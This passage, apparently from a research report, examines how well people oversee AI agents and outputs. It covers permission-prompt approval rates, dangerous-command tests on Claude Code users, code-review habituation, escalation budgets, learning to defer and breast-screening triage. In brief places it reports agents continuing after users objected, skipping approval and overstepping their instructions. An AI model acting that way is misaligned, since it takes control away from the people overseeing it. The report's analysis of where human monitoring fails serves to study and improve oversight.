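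Plans are usually in ordinary language, but a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents the study examined. In 80, users had let actions run without approval, and in 31, including a few of the same incidents, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision.

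Sometimes even an attentive supervisor can't stop an AI agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 failures involving agents. In 60, nobody had a chance to intervene because the agent acted too quickly or didn't pause for approval. In 42, someone noticed the problem but couldn't regain control, most often because the agent carried on after the user objected.

### Approving 97% of prompts

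The largest body of data on permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of prompts.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. On its own, that rate is weak evidence, for the same reason that a high override rate is weak evidence of alert fatigue. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The difference between how users treat commands and plans is more informative, since it suggests that they read some of what the agent shows them. But people can reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% rejection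 rate doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They may have replaced approval of each step with looser supervision of the whole job, but the interruption rate can't show whether they catch more mistakes that way.

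### One dangerous command per tester

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, an AI model that reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky.

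The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The rest of this table follows from Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed. Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

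Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue or habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Anthropic does not say that it placed the command at random. If the testers who got through 50 prompts clicked fastest, they might have missed a dangerous command even early in the session, and the decline due to fatigue or habituation would be smaller than the figures suggest.

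Even if the decline over the session was real, it would explain only about 4% of the 910 misses. If everyone had done as well as the early group, the testers would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved 874.

The danger in these commands was easy to see, so most of the testers probably did not read them or did not care what happened. Not caring would have been fairly reasonable, because deleting files in a test environment does the tester no harm. Some testers may also have brought a habit of clicking "allow" from their own work, or formed one within the first few prompts. People protecting their own code might do better, though these testers were paid professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them.

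Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual subscribers. Auto mode also makes its product more convenient, because the agent can work longer without interruption. Anthropic was more cautious in the earlier post, where it reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. It warned then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that people review such changes. This advice depends on people reading more carefully when the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

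Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison was observational, so people who approved actions by hand may have been doing different work from those who used auto mode.

### When the prompts are in plain English

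Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people with clearer prompts, which described each action in plain language. The 113 participants, none of whom had a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

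The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those that went too far and refused about 6% of the necessary ones. By the standard formulas, these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a response bias (c) of about 0.7, so participants could tell the two kinds of action apart reasonably well but were reluctant to refuse. The study took about 11 minutes on average, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate for actions that went too far falls to 32%.

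Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the assistant should always go ahead, ask first or never act. They chose "ask first" for 81% of the rules. They then received an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. If the number of prompts were the main problem, this group should have been more careful. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan assigned all the late recruits to this group. Like everyone else, participants in this group reported feeling in control.

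### Tests that couldn't find the error

Reviewing finished work gives people more time and evidence, but they still miss a lot. In the controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but violated one written requirement, which made the defect silent. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

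Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, so they were not simply approving the work without scrutiny. But they tested a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases. With those tests, they produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognized it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two of the 28 without such a test.

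People had the most trouble deciding what to test. In one task, the agent had to add up charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Nine of the 12 people given this defect fixed it, while only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking.

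Knowing Python seemed to help, while experience with AI agents did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. The overall rate may be a poor guide to ordinary work. Four of every six tasks contained a defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most supervisors do. But the tasks were exercises, and one participant said they put in less effort because the stakes felt low.

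### Feeling careful and finding errors

In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking these programmers whether they were sure. Seeing their results halfway through did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

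Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they caught. But they gave these ratings afterward, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught the defect, though they presumably spent part of that time fixing it.

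A better display can increase confidence without improving accuracy much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that searches the web. They first watched 12 people use it for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

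The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and stated its assumptions. Twelve new participants judged whether answers were right, using the old display for half the answers and the new one for the rest. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 of 48 with the new one. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. With so few participants, the true rise could be much smaller or larger. One possible cause is that the check marks relied on the agent's own record, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met still got a green mark.

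### What changes with repetition

Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said that an obvious mistake made them check later work more carefully, but the effect may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, and one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

The 9% comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The paper also seems to contain a small counting error. It gives a success rate of 40% for all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 successes, but the two groups add up to 13. The success rate was almost the same, 39%, for defects that came before a visible failure, so there is no sign that seeing a failure helped overall. The idea that one success is enough to restore people's trust is plausible, but testing it would take a much larger experiment.

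Better evidence of a lasting change comes from public software projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Ordinary tiredness should pass overnight, so it can't easily explain a gradual change over months. A growing backlog might explain it, since the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

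The reviewers may also have been right to approve more. The agents were updated during those months, and better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), complicates the idea that reviewers had become careless, since it found no decline in how specific or constructive their comments were. However, reviewers who approve code without comment leave no text to analyze, so this shows only that the remaining comments were as specific and constructive as before.

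Reviewers' approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. They approved agents' code less often than people's code in January, but about 10 percentage points more often by June. This matters for the habit route because whatever made reviewers more lenient toward agents apparently did not spread even to other code in the same projects. However, the comparison uses monthly averages, and too few reviewers had enough data to track individually.

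### Is overseeing AI tiring?

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers about what they called "AI brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Respondents had to judge for themselves what caused their fatigue, and a single episode would be enough for them to answer yes.

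People in the survey whose jobs involved more AI oversight also reported 12% more mental fatigue, 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload than those with less, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*. They may also have had harder jobs or longer hours, so the oversight may not have caused the differences. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes, but nobody checked their work to confirm this.

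Letting AI do repetitive tasks was associated with less burnout, but not necessarily less mental fatigue, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Axios reports more optimistically that handing off these tasks can reduce "brain fry". ITPro's account is plausible because burnout is mainly emotional and physical distress, whereas mental fatigue comes from straining attention and memory. Workers may be glad to hand over dull tasks but still end the day tired from the demanding ones that remain.

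Even a small amount of AI work takes effort to check. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code increased developers' workload, regardless of their experience or the code's length. They still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own. In an interview for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a developer described checking AI output line by line because they were accountable for it.

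Tate and Yang write in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that expert reviewers in New Zealand used to do about 20% of the work on a document and now do more than 80%, and that they sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. The paper draws on an industry panel and conversations with organizations, not a formal interview study. Experts who burn out and leave may be replaced by junior colleagues who are more willing to trust AI output and approve it quickly.

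The change from 20% to 80% does not necessarily mean that reviewers are doing more work. Suppose a writer used to spend 40 hours on a report and the reviewer spent ten, or 20% of the total. If AI cuts the writer's time to half an hour and the reviewer still needs ten hours, her share rises to 95%, although she does no extra work on that report. Her workload grows when the writer uses the time saved to send her many more reports.

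### Fatigue, habit or difficulty

Companies often call careless approval "approval fatigue". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity use the term for people who get used to confirmation prompts and stop examining them. Like alert fatigue, this could happen to someone who isn't tired.

| Finding | Most likely cause | What else could explain it |
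|---|---|---|
| Testers approved 83% of dangerous commands early in a session | Not reading, or not caring | Habits from earlier work |
| Refusals fell from 17% to 5% | Habit or fatigue | Different testers |
| People approved 40% of an assistant's excessive actions | Difficulty judging what the task allowed | They wanted some of them |
| Programmers missed 61% of silent defects | Difficulty choosing the right test | Low stakes |
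| Approvals of agents' code rose over seven months | Habit | Better code, or a backlog |
| Workers with more AI oversight felt more tired | Fatigue | Harder jobs |

Only the survey provides clear evidence of fatigue, and it did not measure missed errors. A fairly simple experiment could test whether fatigue or habit caused the fall among Anthropic's testers. Some testers could take a break after 50 prompts, while others continue with different-looking prompts. If the break helped more, fatigue would be the better explanation.

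In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done on the first three tasks. Practice and feedback had more effect than any fatigue, so fatigue was not the main problem.

Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% in the gym class task. The researchers randomized who received which defect, so the ambient content participants had read earlier that day is very unlikely to explain the gap.

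## How much should an oversight scheme send to its human reviewers?

Most companies can't afford to have people carefully check everything their AI systems produce, so they have to set an escalation rate (the share of outputs or actions that go to a person for a decision) and choose which items to send. The choice of items usually matters more than the rate.

### Fifty checks for a thousand outputs

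Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and the reviewers have time for 50 careful checks. If an output contains an error, a check has an 80% chance of finding it. The losses below are multiples of the loss from one routine error.

| Class | Items | Share wrong | Loss per error | Expected loss | Saved per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 1% | 1 | 9 | 0.008 |
| Moderate | 90 | 5% | 20 | 90 | 0.8 |
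| Critical | 10 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 |

The last column is the chance of an error times the chance of finding it times the loss, as in the break-even rule. One check on a critical item prevents as much expected loss as 10,000 checks on routine items.

If nobody checked anything, the company would lose 1,099 a day on average. Spreading the 50 checks evenly would cover 5% of each class and save about 44. Checking all ten critical items and 40 moderate ones would save 832, about 19 times as much, with the same staff and escalation rate. Checking all 1,000 outputs would save only 879.

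The company could do better still by checking the critical items twice. After one check each, they carry an expected loss of 200. If a second reader caught 80% of the errors the first one missed, her ten checks would save another 160, whereas ten checks on moderate items would save 8. She would probably catch less than 80%, because an error that one careful reader misses is often hard to see. But the second check saves more than checking moderate items as long as she catches more than 4% of the missed errors.

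### Why some checks should be random

Under this plan nobody reviews the routine items, so the company would record no errors among them whether 1% or 20% were wrong. A manager could easily mistake the empty record for proof that the sorting works.

Moving five of the daily checks from moderate items to randomly chosen routine ones costs about 4 a day and gives the company 100 random checks in 20 days. In that time, the reviewers should find about one error if 1% of routine items are wrong, and about eight if a software update has raised the rate to 10%. The items have to be chosen at random because reviewers who pick whatever looks odd may find more errors but can't tell how common errors are in the rest.

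Random checks can also reveal items in the wrong class. Suppose that 1% of the items labeled routine, or nine a day, are really critical. They add about 900 to the expected daily loss, and five random checks a day will find one every 20 days on average. That is slow, but without random checks the company would learn of the problem only from the damage. Random checks help little with rarer mistakes. If one routine item in 10,000 were really critical, it would take about 2,000 days to find the first.

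The people doing these checks make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, their false alarms can swamp the result. Suppose they check 500 routine items, 1% of them wrong, and wrongly report 5% of the correct ones. They will report about four real errors and 25 false ones, which suggests an error rate of nearly 6%. The company can correct for this if it knows how reliable its checkers are:

true error rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

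where r is the share of items they report, s is their hit rate and f is their false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05), or 1%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on using human audits to estimate how accurate an AI system is, explains that s and f can come from examples whose right answers experts have settled. If nobody knows how reliable the checkers are, one judgment per item is generally not enough to work out the system's accuracy. A simple precaution is to have a second person look at every reported error, which in this case means about 29 extra checks.

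### What if reviewers tire?

The example assumes that the 50th check is as good as the first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. If each review makes the next one worse, sending a reviewer more items could make the whole system less safe.

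Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works through a model of this for coding agents. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and escalates the others. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions she has reviewed and C is her capacity. With C = 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25 she sees. By the 50th review she stops half, and from the 65th onward she stops one in five.

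If the software escalates too little, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it escalates too much, the reviewer is worn out by the time she sees them. The best rate lies in between:

| Capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

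Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measured it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from it. The data are 125 actions that Turan selected for their difficulty and labeled alone. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately, so which actions count as dangerous is open to dispute.

The percentages would not carry over to ordinary work. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, meaning that they needed a person's approval or should have been blocked, whereas nearly all of an agent's actions in a normal session are harmless. A reviewer can also do only so many reviews, however many actions the agent takes. Escalating 64% of 125 actions means 80 reviews, but escalating 64% of 1,000 means 640, and the reviewer would already be exhausted for nearly all of them.

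The order of the queue also matters. If the actions came in random order, the formula implies that escalating everything with C = 25 would let about 51% of the dangerous ones through. Turan's figure is 57%, so the dangerous actions must have come later than average in the simulation. If they had all come first, only about 37% would have got through, fewer than at the supposedly best escalation rate. A reviewer may therefore gain more from sorting her queue by risk than from shortening it, because she would reach the dangerous items before the harmless ones could tire her. A radiologist can sort a day's scans this way, but someone supervising an agent usually can't, because the agent waits for each answer before taking its next step.

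The model is also far too optimistic about people. Its reviewer starts out perfect and still stops at least 20% of dangerous actions when exhausted, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A company whose staff behave like those testers would gain little from fine-tuning its escalation rate until it got them to read the prompts. People who want a harmful action approved can also exploit a crowded queue, which is another reason to keep routine actions out of it.

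### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. A model learns which cases to decide automatically and which to pass to a person. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace it to a simpler method from 1970, in which a computer passes on any case where its confidence is low. That method ignores whether the person would do any better. Suppose software has a 70% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and the radiologist has a 60% chance. Learning to defer would leave the scan with the software despite its low confidence. If the chances were 90% and 98%, it would send the scan to the radiologist even though the software's confidence is fairly high.

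The basic version assumes that people have unlimited time, so a fraud analyst who is better than the software and all her colleagues at every kind of case gets every case. Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a system called DeCCaF that accounts for limits on each analyst's workload. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost within those limits.

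The best analyst should get the case where she most reduces the expected harm from mistakes, which is not always the hardest case or the one where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of getting the first of two cases right and Ben has a 90% chance. On the second case, Ana has an 80% chance and Ben has a 60% chance. If each can take only one case, Ana should take the second, where she raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points instead of 5. But if a mistake on the first case would do ten times as much harm, she should take the first, because 5 × 10 is more than 20.

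Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. They tested it on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts. They used simulated analysts because data in which many real experts judge the same cases are scarce and expensive to collect.

DeCCaF limits how many cases an analyst gets but assumes she does as well on the last as on the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, takes into account both the case and how many cases the person has already handled. They train it with simulated people who improve briefly as they warm up and then get worse along an S-shaped curve.

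In tests on everyday photographs, FALCON was more accurate than the best rival method by 0.8 percentage points when the simulated person hardly tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. These figures are averages over every way of dividing the work between software and person, and each method had trained on the fatigue pattern it faced. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every case tires their simulated people equally, whereas real cases vary widely in difficulty.

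They also tried a fatigue curve measured in real people. In an older study of mammogram reading, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That decline is much gentler than the one Turan assumed, and it almost removes the case for escalating less because of fatigue. If the decline continued at the same pace, a reviewer who saw all 125 of Turan's actions in random order would miss about 30% of the dangerous ones. If perfect software sent her only the 83 dangerous actions, she would miss about 27%. But if the software wrongly let four of the 83 through, more dangerous actions would be missed overall than if she had reviewed all 125.

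People's performance may decline faster when they approve an agent's prompts than when they read mammograms, but nobody has fully measured the decline for prompts. Until someone does, limited time is a stronger reason than fatigue to send reviewers less.

### Equal accuracy, unequal workloads

How much a company needs to escalate also depends on whether its AI system is less confident when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI company Scale AI, show this with 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a confidence level with its answer. The researchers then applied a rule that accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a person.

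With this rule, the share of cases that end up right is

(1 − e) × a + e × h

where e is the escalation rate, a is the share of accepted answers that are right, and h is the share of escalated cases that the person gets right. Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. To pass, a system had to show with 95% confidence that at least 76% of cases would end up right.

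| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two systems would rank equally on accuracy, but people would have to review 96 more of every 1,000 cases with GPT-5.4, which is 16 more hours of work at ten minutes a case. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

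Comparing systems at a single target is noisy, though. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better. Yet to meet the target, people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Qwen often gave many cases the same confidence level, so the nearest available threshold sent far more of them to review than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed everything.

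No person reviewed any of these cases either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% right, which also caps what the combined system can achieve. At a target of 85%, every system needs people to review more than 90% of cases. GPT-5.4 would meet a 76% target only if reviewers got at least about 80% right, and Sonnet 5 only if they got at least 68% right. A hospital would need to measure its own reviewers' accuracy before relying on either escalation rate.

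The rule also applies only after the AI system has finished, which is too late if an agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically came 18% of the way through, which would be step nine of a 50-step run, and its effects often became visible much later. A reviewer who can check such a run only once might therefore do more good at around step ten than at the end, although about half of the errors would not have happened yet.

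### Breast screening in Sweden

The best real-world test of sending human attention where the risk is highest is MASAI, the Swedish trial in which AI support raised cancer detection and cut the reading workload. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this changed in the AI group. Software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. A person still looked at every woman's images, but two radiologists read only the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

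*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These matter because some are cancers the radiologists missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
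| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 181 readings for each cancer they found, compared with 419 in the other group. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The true interval cancer rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, which met the trial's goal of showing that it was no more than 20% higher.

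Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful, but the trial has not shown that it saved lives.

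MASAI also changed two things at once. The software decided how many radiologists would read each examination, and it showed them the risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. The lower workload came from having fewer readings. The marks and scores probably explain much of the higher detection, since the AI group got fewer readings overall. So the trial can't show what would happen if a hospital used the score only to allocate readers.

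The radiologists did not simply follow the software. Hernström and colleagues had told them to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, and they recalled only 39% of these women. But most of the radiologists were experienced, and the trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England has begun a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

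### When the risk score is wrong

All these schemes depend on a score that can be wrong, and an item scored too low gets less attention than it needs. If the software in the budget example files one of the ten critical items as routine each day, the company loses about 79 of the 832 it was saving, as much as 99 checks on moderate items would save.

Such mistakes are not rare in breast screening. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software used in MASAI correctly classifies most cancers that radiologists find at screening, but only about half of interval cancers. It is therefore less reliable on many of the cancers that radiologists most need help finding.

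A wrong score can also mislead the radiologist who still reads the scan. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores partly to change their expectations, so that they would be slower to recall women with low scores and less likely to miss cancers in women with high ones. This makes good use of the prevalence effect when the scores are right. But if a woman with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her scan instead of two, and that radiologist expects to find nothing.

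An AI system's stated confidence can be badly off too. Chatrath and colleagues found that some Gemini models claimed 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, though the three they tested were right only about 71% of the time overall. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows how to choose a threshold for a given review budget. It assumes that scores are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the items given a 10% risk of error are wrong, and advises companies to check this before they set a threshold. It also assumes that reviewers are always right, but no group of reviewers described so far comes close to that.

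Companies can partly protect themselves by relying more on stakes than on the AI system's confidence. In the budget example, error rates differ by a factor of ten between classes, but losses differ by a factor of 1,000. A company that knew nothing about the error rates and ranked items only by the loss a mistake would cause would still check the same 50 items and save the same 832. It can often judge the stakes with simple rules, such as treating any payment above a certain size as critical, and then use the system's confidence to choose among items with similar stakes.

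Rules based on stakes fail when an item looks less important than it is, such as a command to run an ordinary-looking setup file that could contain anything. The company should treat that command as critical until someone has opened the file. This will send some harmless items to reviewers, but in this example one careful check on a critical item is worth 100 on moderate ones, so many unnecessary checks are better than missing one critical item.

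## Which measures reduce the load or keep reviewers alert?

Publishers, software projects and employers have tried to reduce the number of outputs, shorten the time needed to check each one and keep reviewers alert, which sorting outputs by risk does not do. Lawmakers have added duties for the people in charge. Some of these measures have mostly moved the work to other people.

### Caps and fees

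On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. That shows no sign of a slowdown, since doubling in two years works out at just under 3% a month. One month proves little, and the total might have been higher without the cap. But a cap on individuals limits teams only loosely, because three coauthors who take turns can submit six papers a month.

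Conferences are trying caps on the number of submissions that can list the same author. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) gives the 2027 limits as 20 papers per author at ICLR and 25 at CVPR, two of the largest AI conferences. *Position* (2026), which proposes a credit system for reviewers, predicts little relief from these caps, because a team whose best-known member has reached the limit can remove that name and submit the paper anyway.

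A cap could still improve the quality of submissions. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, notes that authors at one conference estimated their chance of acceptance at 70% when it was about 25%. Authors are better at ranking their own papers. At another conference, their rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. A cap relies only on this ranking, whereas a fee depends on each author's guess about whether a paper is worth the price.

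In Lawford's model, if every author has ten papers, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and submits them all, the average quality of submissions is 0.5. A cap of two submissions per author raises the average to 0.86. A fee that produces the same number of submissions raises it to 0.90 if it deters everyone equally, because an author with four good papers can submit all four. The fee loses its advantage over the cap once authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% around the average.

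Fees can also exclude people. If half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the rest, and each author has eight papers when reviewers can handle only two per author, a fee high enough to keep the total within that limit stops the more sensitive half from submitting anything. The excluded authors are likely to be students and researchers at poor universities, and nothing in the model makes their papers worse.

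Software projects have more often removed a reward than charged a fee. Google paused payments for bug reports on open-source software in October because its staff could not keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). The curl project ended its own bounty and now allows each contributor only two open code changes at a time. It also sends reports of minor flaws to a public tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg writes that over 90% of past submissions could quickly be judged less than high severity. However, attackers can read the public reports before curl has fixed the flaws.

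Restrictions like these hurt newcomers most. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 294 projects and found that the acceptance rate for one-time contributors' code changes in 2025 was 18% below what earlier trends predicted. Worse submissions probably explain part of that shortfall. But projects recruit future maintainers from newcomers, so turning them away to save reviewers' time may leave a project with fewer reviewers later.

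### Disclosure, filters and reporting buttons

Requiring people to disclose AI use puts honest submitters at a disadvantage. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments in which disclosing AI use made people less trusted. It is better to penalize unchecked errors, because anyone can confirm that a reference doesn't exist, but there is no reliable way to prove who wrote a paragraph. arXiv now bans authors for a year if it finds incontrovertible evidence that they submitted AI errors, such as invented references. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule at scale.

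Email spam is an encouraging precedent for filters. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* claims that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, though it does not give the share of genuine email blocked by mistake. Spam is easier to filter, because spammers send similar messages to millions of people and recipients don't mind losing advertisements. About 15% of the reports curl receives describe real vulnerabilities. A filter that discarded 90% of the other reports and 10% of the real ones would cut 1,000 reports to 220, but would lose 15 reports of real vulnerabilities.

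Filters can also attract more submissions. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) shows that AI screening shortens peer review only if it frees more of reviewers' time than the extra submissions take up. If an AI filter rejects 30% of 1,000 papers, reviewers have 700 to read. If easier writing then raises submissions to 1,500, they have 1,050. The filter helps least with papers that are technically sound but unimportant. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model in which overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which encourages people to submit more papers and so adds to the load. *Change the Funnel* proposes that each submission name one of its authors as a reader, so that the number of readers grows with the number of papers.

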